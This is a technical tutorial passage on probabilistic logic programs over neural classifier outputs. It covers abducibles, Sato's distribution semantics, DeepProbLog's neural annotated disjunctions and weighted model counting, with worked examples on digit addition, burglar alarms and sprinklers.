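# Probabilistic Logic Programs over Neural Network Outputs: Distributions, Abducibles and Thresholds

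## Logic programs, abducibles and classifier outputs

A neural classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and returns a number for each possible label. A logic program is a set of rules over statements that are either true or false. Neurosymbolic systems combine the two, using the network to process the raw input and the rules to derive the desired conclusion. The usual test case is adding handwritten digits. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also describes a more realistic case, in which a network turns a short text into probabilities for family relations (sister, aunt, parent) and kinship rules then determine how one person in the text is related to another.

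The rules can't use the network's numerical outputs directly, so an intermediate step is needed, and systems differ in what that step is. Comparing the systems requires some basic logic programming and a clear idea of what a classifier's output is.

### Facts, rules and deduction

Logic programming goes back to the early 1970s. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) dates the first complete version of Prolog, its most prominent language, to 1972.

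The smallest statement in such a language is an atom, which is the name of a property or relation followed by its arguments in brackets. For example, the atom `digit(image1, 2)` means that image 1 shows a 2. A fact is an atom that the program asserts unconditionally. A rule has a head and a body, and the head is true when every atom in the body is true (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*). The rule below is slightly adapted from the one that *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) uses to introduce its language.

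```
sum(Z) :- digit(image1, X), digit(image2, Y), Z is X + Y.
```

The sign `:-` stands for "if" and each comma for "and". Capital letters are variables, and the rule holds for every value they can take. The rule means that the sum is Z if image 1 shows X, image 2 shows Y, and Z = X + Y.

Deduction is the step from facts to what follows from them. If the program also contains the facts `digit(image1, 2)` and `digit(image2, 3)`, then setting X = 2 and Y = 3 makes both digit atoms in the body true, and the arithmetic gives Z = 5, so `sum(5)` is true. The query `sum(4)` gets the answer no, even though the program doesn't state that it is false, because logic programs usually follow the closed world assumption, under which anything the program cannot establish counts as false.

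The rule takes the `digit` atoms as given and doesn't mention pixels. This separation is much of the appeal because, as Manhaeve and colleagues point out, the network only has to learn what single digits look like and can then be reused for adding multi-digit numbers without further training.

### Abducibles and integrity constraints

In an ordinary logic program the programmer supplies the facts. An abductive logic program leaves some of them open. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, define it as a triple:

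- a logic program, meaning a finite set of rules (a fact is a rule with an empty body);
- a set of abducibles, which are atoms that no rule has as its head;
- a finite set of integrity constraints, each of which declares some combination of atoms impossible.

An abducible may be assumed true or false, independently of the others. An assignment is a complete choice of truth values for the abducibles. In the digit program, the abducibles are the `digit` atoms, and the addition rule determines which other atoms are true under a given assignment. The conclusions that the rules derive from the abducibles, here the `sum` atoms, are the outcomes.

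Poole (1992), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, calls abducibles "hypotheses" or "assumables". Manhaeve and colleagues, following the language ProbLog, call them probabilistic facts once a probability is attached. Poole's definition, like the one above, forbids rules that derive an abducible, but he argues that this restricts programmers little in practice. If an atom has rules of its own but might also just happen to be true, the programmer can add a new hypothesis, "it happens to be true", and a rule that derives the atom from it.

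Integrity constraints do real work even in a tiny example. Suppose that the two images can show only the digits 1, 2 or 3. There are then six abducibles, three for each image, and 2⁶ = 64 assignments. Most are nonsense: in some of them image 1 shows a 1 and a 3 at once, in others it shows no digit at all. A constraint looks like a rule with `false` as its head:

```
false :- digit(image1, X), digit(image1, Y), X \= Y.
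```

(`\=` means "differs from".) With the same constraint for image 2, and another pair of constraints to exclude images without a digit, nine assignments remain, one for each pair of digits. Poole's language has this kind of constraint built in, and no other. A "disjoint declaration" lists a group of hypotheses of which exactly one holds, so it fits the labels of a digit classifier.

### From outcomes back to abducibles

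Deduction derives outcomes from abducibles. For example, if we assume a 2 and a 3, we can derive 5. Abduction starts from an observed or desired outcome and looks for assumptions from which it would follow. Kakas's encyclopedia entry *Abduction* mentions the description "deduction in reverse".

An explanation of an outcome is a set of abducibles that meets two conditions, which Poole states as follows. Together with the rules, the set must be enough to derive the outcome. And together with the rules and constraints, it must not lead to `false`. For the digit program the explanations are easy to list, with the digit of image 1 first in each pair:

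| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| sum is 2 | (1, 1) |
| sum is 3 | (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| sum is 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) |
| sum is 5 | (2, 3), (3, 2) |
| sum is 6 | (3, 3) |

A pair of digits has only one sum, but several pairs can have the same sum. Learning that the sum is 4 rules out six of the nine pairs but doesn't determine the digit in either image. This asymmetry matters for nearly everything that follows.

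Explanations must consist of abducibles because, as Kakas points out, an observation could otherwise explain itself (the sum is 4 because the sum is 4). Declaring in advance which atoms may appear in an explanation fixes the level at which explanations must stop. The constraints then filter the remaining explanations. Rückschloß and Weitkämper write observations themselves as constraints. In their example, a sensor turns a sprinkler on when the sky is not cloudy, and cloudiness is the only abducible. Adding the constraint that the sprinkler cannot be off removes the cloudy world and leaves the sunny one.

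An explanation need not specify every abducible. Poole uses a chain of three inverters, electronic gates that turn on into off and off into on. Each gate may be working, shorted or blown, and a blown gate always outputs off. So "the third gate is blown" explains why the chain outputs off, whatever the state of the first two gates. In the digit program, however, every sum depends on both images, so each explanation picks out exactly one of the nine permitted assignments.

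People used abduction to interpret images before neural networks existed. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan numerals carved as the heads of gods. Bowditch first read one glyph as a 9, but the dates calculated from that reading contradicted the dates on the tablet. He tried other numbers with similar glyphs until the calendar arithmetic came out right, and found that the glyph was a 1. The paper's system similarly uses abduction to replace digits that a network has misread with digits that make an equation consistent.

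### A chess board with three outcomes

Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, use an example with many more abducibles and only three outcomes. A three-by-three chessboard holds a black king and two white pieces of different types. Each abducible has the form `at(P, (X, Y))`, meaning that a piece of type P is on the cell with coordinates X and Y. There are 63 abducibles, one for each combination of the seven piece types (the black king and six white types) and nine cells. The outcome is *safe* if the black king has a valid move, and otherwise *draw* (stalemate) or *mate*.

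Five integrity constraints rule out invalid boards. No type of piece may stand on two cells, no two pieces may share a cell, the kings may not attack each other, there may be at most one black piece, and there may be at most two white pieces. A further formula requires the black king and two white pieces to be present. Together, these conditions reduce the 2⁶³ possible assignments to 6,160 boards.

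If a white queen is on (1,1), a white bishop on (3,1) and the black king on (2,3), deduction gives safe, because the king can move to (3,2), which neither white piece attacks. If the bishop is replaced with a rook, that cell is attacked too. The king is then not in check but has no legal move, so the outcome is draw. A network that mistakes one piece for another can therefore change the outcome, even if it classifies the rest of the board correctly. On other boards the same error would change nothing. The effect of an error depends on the rules, and the network alone has no information about that effect.

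Given the outcome *safe*, abduction returns every permitted board on which the black king can move. Each such board is an explanation of the outcome, which Tsamoura and Michael call an abductive proof.

### What a classifier returns

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label. The scores can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and most classifiers pass them through a function called softmax. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the output for label $i$ is

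$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.357, 0.134 and 0 for the digits 1, 2 and 3 become roughly 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. The result is a probability vector, with one number between 0 and 1 for each label, and it has the form of a probability distribution. However, softmax does not guarantee that 40 per cent of the images assigned 0.40 for the digit 1 actually show a 1.

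Since $e^{s}$ is never zero, softmax gives every digit a nonzero probability, however clear the image. Any cutoff for ignoring very small probabilities is left to the step after the network.

The addition rule needs `digit(image1, X)` to be true for some X, but the classifier gives only a probability for each X. An ordinary logic program treats every atom as either true or false and cannot represent one as true to degree 0.40. All six `digit` atoms have positive probability, but adding them all as facts would let the rule derive every sum from 2 to 6 and would violate the constraint that an image shows one digit. Without any of them, the rule derives no sum.

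The network's numbers therefore have to be translated into atoms. Tsamoura and Michael use a separate component for this, the translator. For the chess board, the network might return eight numbers for each cell (empty, or one of the seven pieces), 72 in all. The simplest translator they describe passes on the atom for the most confident prediction in each cell and discards the rest of the vector. Other systems pass on the whole vector. The first version of the DeepProbLog language, in *DeepProbLog* (2018), has a declaration that names a network, an input image and the labels 0 to 9, and creates one `digit` atom for each label with the network's probability attached. The engine for graphics processors presented in *XLOG* (2026) does much the same, turning the softmax vector into a set of weighted facts, one per label.

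### Two images and one question

The difference between these translations shows up in an example small enough to work through by hand. A classifier has processed two images, each of which shows a 1, a 2 or a 3, and has returned these vectors:

| | digit 1 | digit 2 | digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| image 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The rule is the addition rule, the abducibles are the six `digit` atoms, and the constraints allow one digit per image. In Valentin and colleagues' more general terms, there are two variables with three possible values each, and a fixed function, here addition, maps every complete choice of values to one output.

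The digit 1 is the most probable for both images, but not by much. For image 1, the other two digits together have more than half of the probability. Which sum should the system report?

The three candidate answers below use the same network output and the same rule, so any disagreement between them comes from how each one connects the output to the rule.

- Sum over all assignments. Keep all nine pairs of digits, give each pair a probability calculated from the two vectors, and add up the probabilities of the pairs that lead to the same sum. The system reports the sum with the largest total, or the totals for all five sums.
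- Threshold first. Turn each vector into one definite fact before any rule comes into play, for example by taking the label with the highest number, and let the rule add the two digits.
- Choose the best explanation. Keep several candidate digits for each image, search for the single most probable pair that fits the constraints and anything already known about the sum, and report the sum of that pair.

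## Probabilities on abducibles and what they mean for outcomes

Summing over all assignments requires a probability for each assignment and a way to turn those into a probability for each outcome. Logic programmers had worked out both by the mid-1990s, long before anyone took the probabilities from a neural network. Poole did so in a language called probabilistic Horn abduction ("Horn" refers to rules without negation, like the addition rule). In 1995, Taisuke Sato published a more general definition called the distribution semantics, which ProbLog also uses. Sato and Kameya (2001), in *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-statistical Modeling*, call the resulting approach "statistical abduction" because facts with probabilities serve as the abducibles.

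### From assignments to outcomes

The usual example is a burglar alarm that earthquakes also set off. The program below is the core of the one in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013).

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The number before `::` is the probability that the atom is true. `burglary` and `earthquake` are the abducibles and `alarm` is the outcome. Two abducibles give four assignments:

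| burglary | earthquake | probability | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | true |
| true | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | true |
| false | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | true |
| false | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | false |

The rules derive the alarm from the first three assignments, so its probability is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.28.

In general, let $A$ be the set of abducibles, $p_a$ the probability of abducible $a$, and $R$ the rules. An assignment is a subset $E$ of $A$, containing the abducibles that are true. Its probability is

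$$P(E) = \prod_{a \in E} p_a \prod_{a \in A \setminus E} (1 - p_a)$$

and the probability of an outcome $q$ is

$$P(q) = \sum_{E \subseteq A \,:\, R \cup E \,\models\, q} P(E)$$

where $R \cup E \models q$ means that the rules derive $q$ from the abducibles in $E$. These two formulas are the distribution semantics for a finite program. They rely on each assignment settling every outcome one way or the other. Rules without negation always do this, whereas some programs with negation have several models for one assignment and need a further convention.

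The first formula multiplies probabilities because it assumes the abducibles are independent. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) calls this "Sato's independence assumption". Sato used independent on-off switches in 1995, but the definition in Sato and Kameya's paper allows any joint distribution over the facts, which the rules then extend to the outcomes. Assuming independence is optional, but it keeps the calculation manageable. The general definition also covers programs with infinitely many abducibles, which recursive rules can easily produce. A single assignment then typically has probability zero, so the definition gives probabilities to sets of assignments.

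We account for observations with conditional probability, $P(q \mid e) = P(q \wedge e) / P(e)$. The alarm rings in assignments with a total probability of 0.28, and burglary is true in 0.10 of that, so observing the alarm raises the probability of burglary from 0.1 to about 0.36. If we then learn of an earthquake, only the first and third rows of the table remain, and the probability of burglary falls back to 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm.

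So burglary and earthquake are independent until someone hears the alarm, which makes them dependent. Poole says explicitly that the independence assumption covers only unconditional probabilities.

### Why the probabilities of explanations do not simply add up

Going through every assignment is slow, since $n$ abducibles have $2^n$ of them. Working with explanations is a shortcut because they can leave irrelevant abducibles open, but adding their probabilities overcounts any assignment in which more than one explanation holds. The alarm has two minimal explanations, {burglary} with probability 0.1 and {earthquake} with probability 0.2. Their sum is 0.30, but the correct probability is 0.28, because the sum counts the assignment with both a burglary and an earthquake twice, and that assignment has probability 0.02. With more likely causes, the sum can exceed 1. At 0.6 and 0.7 it would be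 1.3, when the correct figure is 0.88.

The overlap also affects anything that depends on the alarm. In De Raedt and Kimmig's full program, a neighbour called Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and calls if she does. The explanations of her call are {burglary, Mary hears}, with probability 0.07, and {earthquake, Mary hears}, with probability 0.14. These probabilities add up to 0.21, but the correct probability that she calls is 0.196.

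Poole deals with this by restricting the programmer. The bodies of the rules for an atom must be mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of them can be true together. The alarm program breaks this condition, and the repair is to add a condition to its second rule:

```
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- no_burglary, earthquake.
```

Here `no_burglary` is an atom that is true exactly when `burglary` is false. The explanations now have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and their sum, 0.28, is correct. The language doesn't enforce the condition. Poole leaves that to the user and doesn't guarantee correct probabilities if the program violates it.

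Sato and Kameya impose the same requirement for efficiency. They note that a program can do without it by splitting its explanations into exclusive pieces, but the work can grow exponentially. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) point out in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* that ProbLog has no such restriction. So the two alarm rules can stay as they were, and the system must handle the overlap.

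Poole noticed that when rules are made exclusive, the choice of which rule gets the extra condition affects the probabilities of the individual explanations but not their total. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.10 and an earthquake 0.11. If the earthquake rule gets the extra condition, the burglary explanation has probability 0.10 and the earthquake explanation 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099, so burglary is more likely. If the burglary rule gets it, the earthquake explanation has probability 0.11 and the burglary explanation 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089, so earthquake is more likely. Poole considers this kind of problem endemic to methods that look for the most likely diagnosis, and avoids it by using explanations only to calculate the total.

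These problems do not arise in the digit program. Each of its explanations fixes the digits in both images, so no two explanations can hold at once and their probabilities can be added.

### Choices with more than two values

Separate abducibles suit yes-or-no events such as a burglary, but they are a poor fit for an image that can show any of several digits. De Raedt and Kimmig give the example of a ball that is green, red or blue with equal probability. If a program represents the colours as three independent facts, each with probability 1/3, the ball has all three colours with probability 1/27 and none with probability 8/27.

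Poole's disjoint declaration is the remedy, since exactly one of its alternatives holds. Each alternative comes with a probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Later languages have a close relative, the annotated disjunction:

```
1/3::color(green); 1/3::color(red); 1/3::color(blue).
```

The semicolon means "or". The probabilities in an annotated disjunction may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that none of the alternatives is true.

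Different declarations are independent of each other. When the probabilities in each declaration sum to 1, an assignment picks one alternative from each, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the alternatives picked:

$$P(E) = \prod_{g} p_{g,\,E(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the declarations and $E(g)$ is the alternative that $E$ selects from $g$. The factors $1 - p_a$ have gone, because picking one alternative already excludes the rest. A yes-or-no abducible is simply a declaration with two alternatives.

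Poole's chain of three inverters illustrates the arithmetic. Each gate is working with probability 0.95, shorted with probability 0.03 (it then passes its input through unchanged) or blown with probability 0.02, and the input to the chain is on or off with probability 0.5 each. Suppose the input and the output are both off. Three working inverters would turn an off input into an on output, so at least one gate has failed. There are eight mutually exclusive explanations. In the three most probable ones, at 0.01354 each, one gate has shorted and the other two work. The next, at 0.01, is that the third gate has blown. The probabilities of all eight add up to 0.05996.

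Poole calculates a probability of 0.76 that the second gate still works. The probabilities of the explanations in which it works, plus 95 per cent of the probability of the explanation that mentions only the third gate, add up to about 0.0456, which is then divided by 0.05996. Every explanation contributes to the result, and none has even a quarter of the total probability.

Sato and Kameya's example is closer to the digit problem. A person independently inherits one of the genes a, b and o from each parent, and rules map the pair of genes to a blood type. Type A has the explanations (a, a), (a, o) and (o, a), so if $\theta_a$ and $\theta_o$ are the probabilities of inheriting a and o, the probability of type A is $\theta_a^2 + 2\theta_a\theta_o$. The digit problem has the same structure, with digits in place of genes and their sum in place of the blood type.

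Yes-or-no facts can still do the job of an annotated disjunction if the program uses them one after another. De Raedt and Kimmig describe the encoding. A first switch decides whether the first alternative is true. If it isn't, a second switch decides about the second alternative, and so on. Each switch needs the probability of its alternative given that all earlier ones have failed:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - \sum_{j<i} p_j}$$

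In the digit example, the first image has probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 for the digits 1, 2 and 3. The switches get probabilities 0.40, 0.32 / 0.60 ≈ 0.53 and 1, which give the three digits their original probabilities.

De Raedt and Kimmig warn that although this works for the probabilities of outcomes, a search for the single most probable assignment needs more care. In the digit example, when the first switch is on, the second no longer matters but still has a value, so the 0.40 for digit 1 is split between two assignments of about 0.21 and 0.19. Digit 2 has only one assignment, with probability 0.32. The most probable assignment therefore makes the image a 2, even though 1 is the most probable digit.

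### Deterministic rules and uncertain facts

The rules have no probabilities of their own. If a rule's body is true, so is its head. *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (2011) likewise states that negation adds no uncertainty beyond the choices themselves. The idea is much older than logic programming. Poole (2014), in *Probabilistic Programming Languages*, quotes a passage on causal models in genetics, econometrics and physics, where deterministic equations express the causal relationships and chance comes from unobserved variables. The passage attributes this view to Laplace in 1814.

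Most everyday rules have exceptions, of course. A cold can cause sneezing but doesn't always. Poole handles this by adding a hypothesis to the body:

```
sneeze :- cold, cold_caused_sneeze.
```

The rule is now strict, and the probability that a cold leads to sneezing is attached to `cold_caused_sneeze`. Some languages let programmers write a probability directly on a rule. In an example that De Raedt and Kimmig take from earlier work, pulling the trigger of either of two guns causes death with probability 1/6. The same translation gives each rule its own hypothesis, "this gun fires", and pulling both triggers is fatal with probability 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 0.31.

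The ban on rules that derive an abducible follows from the same division of labour. Poole, Sato and Kameya, and Fierens and colleagues all have it. Imagine a program that lists `broken_window` as an abducible with probability 0.05 and also contains this rule:

```
broken_window :- burglary.
```

Burglary has probability 0.1 and implies a broken window, so the probability of a broken window is at least 0.1 and can't be 0.05. The implication also means that the two atoms can't be independent. Anything that follows from a broken window has two overlapping explanations, {broken_window} and {burglary}. Poole's workaround of adding a hypothesis for "it happens to be true" removes the contradiction and the dependence. The 0.05 becomes the probability of a new abducible, "the window broke for some other reason", and `broken_window` becomes an ordinary outcome with two rules and probability 1 − 0.9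 × 0.95 = 0.145. The two explanations still overlap, since a burglary and the other reason can coincide, but an extra condition in one of the rules can now make them exclusive, as in the alarm program.

### Poole's case for independent hypotheses

Poole argues that modellers can satisfy the independence assumption even though many things in the world, such as fire and smoke, go together. The modeller chooses the hypotheses and can choose independent ones, just as someone describing a space can choose perpendicular axes. Where two things depend on each other, the modeller should invent a further hypothesis that explains the dependence. In support, Poole cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, according to which two events that coincide more often than chance would allow have a common cause.

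Poole's program for fire and smoke looks like this in the notation of the alarm program:

```
0.01::fire; 0.99::no_fire.
0.9::fire_makes_smoke.
0.01::smoke_without_fire.
smoke :- fire, fire_makes_smoke.
smoke :- no_fire, smoke_without_fire.
```

The second and third lines contain the invented hypotheses. `fire_makes_smoke` applies when there is a fire, and `smoke_without_fire` applies when there isn't. All three choices are independent, but smoke still depends on fire. The probability of smoke is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189, and the probability of fire and smoke together is 0.009. If fire and smoke were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.0002.

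Poole proves that independent hypotheses plus rules can represent any Bayesian network with finitely many values per variable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences, with a table of conditional probabilities for every variable. Since these networks can represent any joint distribution over finite-valued variables, independent hypotheses plus rules can too.

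This has a price. Smoke needs one invented hypothesis for each value of fire. An alarm that depends on fire and on tampering needs four, and every further yes-or-no influence doubles the number. Poole concedes that the number of hypotheses can be exponential. (The table in the Bayesian network has just as many rows, so the translation itself adds little.)

The modeller also has to find the right hypotheses. Poole gives the example of a gate that may be broken in some unknown way and then produces arbitrary output. It is better to use one hypothesis for the gate being broken, with no mention of time, and separate ones for what a broken gate outputs at each moment. If the program instead had one hypothesis per moment, "the gate is faulty and outputs this value now", these hypotheses would be independent, so finding the gate broken at noon would not make it more likely to be broken a minute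 later.

The representation theorem is sound, but Poole's claim that inventing hypotheses is simpler and more natural than allowing dependent ones is a judgement. Sato and Kameya's general definition allows dependent hypotheses. Poole also assumes that the modeller can choose the hypotheses, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed in advance. Whether the classifier's scores can be treated as independent probabilities is a separate question.

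### Abducibles as external premises

In work on programs without probabilities, Rückschloß and Weitkämper compared abducibles to the external variables in Judea Pearl's causal models, which have an equation for every internal variable and none for the external ones. In July 2026 they extended the comparison to ProbLog. They read a ProbLog program as an abductive logic program plus a function that gives each abducible a probability. On this reading, a rule means that its body causes its head, and declaring something an abducible means treating it as an external premise whose causes lie outside the model.

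The causal reading matters when someone acts on the system being modelled. Here is their sprinkler example as a ProbLog program, with a made-up probability of 0.6 for a cloudy sky:

```
0.6::cloudy.
rain :- cloudy.
sprinkler :- \+ cloudy.
wet :- rain.
wet :- sprinkler.
```

Here `\+` means "not". If a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off, the sky must be cloudy, so it is raining and the road is wet with probability 1. Suppose instead that the passer-by switches the sprinkler off. Rückschloß and Weitkämper model an intervention by deleting every rule that has the forced atom as its head, and adding the atom as a fact if the intervention makes it true. Without the sprinkler rule, the road is wet only when it rains, so the probability is 0.6. The probability of a cloudy sky also stays at 0.6, as it should, because switching off a sprinkler doesn't change the weather.

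Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that this procedure behaves properly for every stratified program, meaning one in which no atom depends on its own negation, even through a chain of rules. The sprinkler program contains a negation but no cycle, so it is stratified.

The proof starts from the fact that each assignment in a stratified program has exactly one model, which receives all of the assignment's probability. If we delete all rules for some atoms and for everything that depends on them, the other atoms keep their truth values under every assignment, because their rules don't use any of the atoms whose rules were deleted. Their probabilities therefore stay the same. Rückschloß and Weitkämper call this property causal irrelevance, meaning that adding unobserved effects doesn't change beliefs about the rest. An intervention changes only the rules for the atoms it forces, so it can only affect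 those atoms and whatever depends on them. With a cycle through negation, one assignment may have several models, so the first step of the proof fails.

Cycles without negation are not a problem. Rückschloß and Weitkämper's example is a pair of neighbouring houses, each of which catches fire if the other is burning. Under the standard semantics of logic programs, every true atom must ultimately follow from facts, so neither house burns unless a fire starts in at least one of them. If the rules were read as equations, they would also allow a world in which both houses burn although no fire started in either. Suppose a fire starts in the first house with probability 0.1 and in the second with probability 0.2. Each house then burns with probability 0.28, by the same calculation as for the alarm. If someone fireproofs the first house, which forces "the first house is on fire" to be false, the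 second burns with probability 0.2.

The theorem guarantees that interventions follow the direction of the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are causally correct, which is up to the programmer. For example, we could reverse the sprinkler rule, so that the sprinkler is an abducible with probability 0.4 and the sky is cloudy whenever the sprinkler is off. This program is also stratified and gives every observation the same probability as before, but intervening to turn the sprinkler off now makes the sky cloudy.

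In the digit program, the digits are clearly the external premises and the sum is their effect. Observing that the sum is 4 changes the probabilities of the digits, but forcing `sum(4)` to be true does not. The program has no rules that explain why an image shows a 2 rather than a 3, so the probabilities of the digits have to come from outside it.

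## Computing outcome probabilities from network outputs

DeepProbLog passes the whole probability vector through the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues start from ProbLog, which already computes the probability of an outcome from the probabilities of its abducibles, and add "the smallest extension that allows us to integrate neural networks". The extension lets a probability in the program come from a network instead of the programmer. ProbLog's semantics and inference method do not change.

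They build on ProbLog, arguing that a system combining logic, probability and neural networks should contain each of them as a special case. A DeepProbLog program without its networks is a ProbLog program, and removing the probabilities as well leaves an ordinary logic program.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2020) applies the idea to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one program can have several models. Its rules are meant to correct the network's mistakes. If the network's output leaves it unclear whether a round object attached to a car is a wheel or a doughnut, common-sense rules can select the wheel, provided that both labels are still available when the rules are applied.

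### Neural facts and neural annotated disjunctions

A neural annotated disjunction declares a set of mutually exclusive abducibles, one per label, whose probabilities a network supplies. With it, the whole digit program takes two lines:

```
nn(m_digit, [I], D, [1,2,3]) :: digit(I, D).
sum(Z) :- digit(image1, X), digit(image2, Y), Z is X + Y.
```

In the first line, `nn` marks the declaration as neural, `m_digit` names the network, `[I]` lists its inputs, and `D` stands for the label, which comes from the list `[1,2,3]`. If we put `image1` in place of `I`, the declaration expands to one alternative per label:

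```
nn(m_digit, [image1], 1) :: digit(image1, 1);
nn(m_digit, [image1], 2) :: digit(image1, 2);
nn(m_digit, [image1], 3) :: digit(image1, 3).
```

Each `nn(...)` expression here stands for a number, namely the network's probability for that label on that image. Running the network fills in the numbers and leaves an ordinary annotated disjunction:

```
0.40::digit(image1, 1); 0.32::digit(image1, 2); 0.28::digit(image1, 3).
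```

The same declaration covers image 2 and any further images, which all share one network. The network can have any architecture as long as its outputs for each input sum to 1.

For yes-or-no questions there is a shorter form, the neural fact. The network returns a single probability $p$ that the atom is true, and the atom is false with probability $1 - p$. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, give the example of a network that predicts cloud from temperature and air pressure:

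```
nn(cloudnet, [T, P]) :: cloudy(T, P).
```

Here `T` is the temperature and `P` is the pressure. The program also has two facts with fixed probabilities, 0.8 for humid air and 0.5 for the sprinkler. Under its rules, clouds and humidity bring rain, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the grass wet. The rules use all three facts in the same way.

In Yang and colleagues' slightly different notation, a "neural atom" can describe a network that answers many questions about one input, such as whether each of a graph's 24 edges lies on the shortest path between two points. NeurASP translates each question into a rule that makes the solver choose exactly one answer. Like other abducibles, these atoms may not be the head of any rule.

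### Replacing the network with its numbers

Manhaeve and colleagues define the meaning of a DeepProbLog program by substitution: run the networks, write their outputs into the program, and read the result as a ProbLog program. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *DeepSWIP*, call this step neural materialisation and state its correctness as a theorem. Fix the network's parameters $\theta$ and its inputs $x$, and let $\mathcal{P}_{\text{mat}}(\theta, x)$ be the program $\mathcal{P}$ with every neural declaration replaced by the corresponding numbers. Then for every formula $\varphi$ built from ground atoms,

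$$P_{\mathcal{P}}(\varphi \mid \theta, x) = P_{\mathcal{P}_{\text{mat}}(\theta, x)}(\varphi)$$

The theorem is unsurprising, because a network with fixed parameters and a fixed image returns fixed numbers, and DeepProbLog's semantics already relies on this substitution. It is useful because it lets us apply results about ProbLog to programs that contain networks. Habib and colleagues use it to answer counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different.

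In their example, a network looks at a traffic camera image and returns 0.30 for free-flowing traffic and 0.70 for a queue. Materialisation turns the network's declaration into an annotated disjunction:

```
0.30::traffic_state(free); 0.70::traffic_state(queued).
```

The program also gives rain a probability of 0.20 and roadworks 0.10. If both occur, there is an incident. A queue or an incident makes the road congested. Congestion causes delays, and an incident leads to rerouting.

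The road is congested with probability 1 − 0.30 × 0.98 ≈ 0.71. Suppose it is raining and the road is congested, and we want to know how likely delays and rerouting would have been if someone had kept the road clear. An older method copies the rules, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one. If the program contains a network, it is unclear whether each copy should evaluate the network separately. Materialisation makes this easy to settle, because the traffic state becomes an abducible, like rain or roadworks, and both worlds share it.

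The probability of a delay drops to 0, since the only rule for delays needs congestion. Rerouting depends on an incident, which can cause congestion but does not result from it, so clearing the road does not change the probability of rerouting. Observing congestion in rain does change it, because the probability of an incident rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.73 ≈ 0.14, where 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73 is the probability of congestion in rain.

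For this calculation, Habib and colleagues assume that the ground program is finite and that each assignment uniquely determines all other atoms. They stress that the answers are exact only relative to the network's probabilities. If 0.70 is a poor estimate, the error carries into everything calculated from it.

The substitution also brings in ProbLog's assumption that facts are independent. Kikaj, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI*, object that this prevents a network from learning how one fact depends on another. In their language, a network can take atoms of the program as input. For example, one network predicts whether block a can move, given whether it is on block b (probability 0.7) and whether it is next to block c (probability 0.4). Its output can differ for each of the four combinations of truth values, so a single probability can no longer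 replace the network before the reasoning starts.

### From a query to a circuit

Once the probabilities are set, we could find a query's probability by listing all assignments and adding up the probabilities of those that make the query true. ProbLog and DeepProbLog avoid this by building a compact arithmetic expression for each query. We use the query `sum(3)` as an example.

The system begins by grounding the program, which means replacing variables with constants. It works backwards from the query and keeps only what can help to derive it. An image of a 3 can't be part of a sum of 3, so the label 3 disappears from both declarations. DeepProbLog then runs the network on the images that remain in the program, which gives:

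```
0.40::digit(image1, 1); 0.32::digit(image1, 2).
0.50::digit(image2, 1); 0.30::digit(image2, 2).
sum(3) :- digit(image1, 1), digit(image2, 2).
sum(3) :- digit(image1, 2), digit(image2, 1).
```

The probabilities for image 1 now add up to 0.72. The missing 0.28 still belongs to the label 3, and the system doesn't redistribute it. Working backwards from the query avoids many rule instances even in small programs. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) count 1,900 instances of the addition rule for the digits 0 to 9, one for every combination of two digits and a sum (10 × 10 × 19). A query for the sum 4 needs five of them.

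The next step collects the explanations in one logical formula. Writing $a_i$ for "image 1 shows $i$" and $b_j$ for "image 2 shows $j$", we get

$$\mathit{sum}(3) \leftrightarrow (a_1 \wedge b_2) \vee (a_2 \wedge b_1)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Finding the probability of the query is now a case of weighted model counting. A model of a formula $T$ is a choice of truth values for its atoms that makes $T$ true. Every atom has one weight for being true and another for being false, and the weighted model count is

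$$\mathrm{WMC}(T, w) = \sum_{m \,\models\, T} \; \prod_{l \in m} w(l)$$

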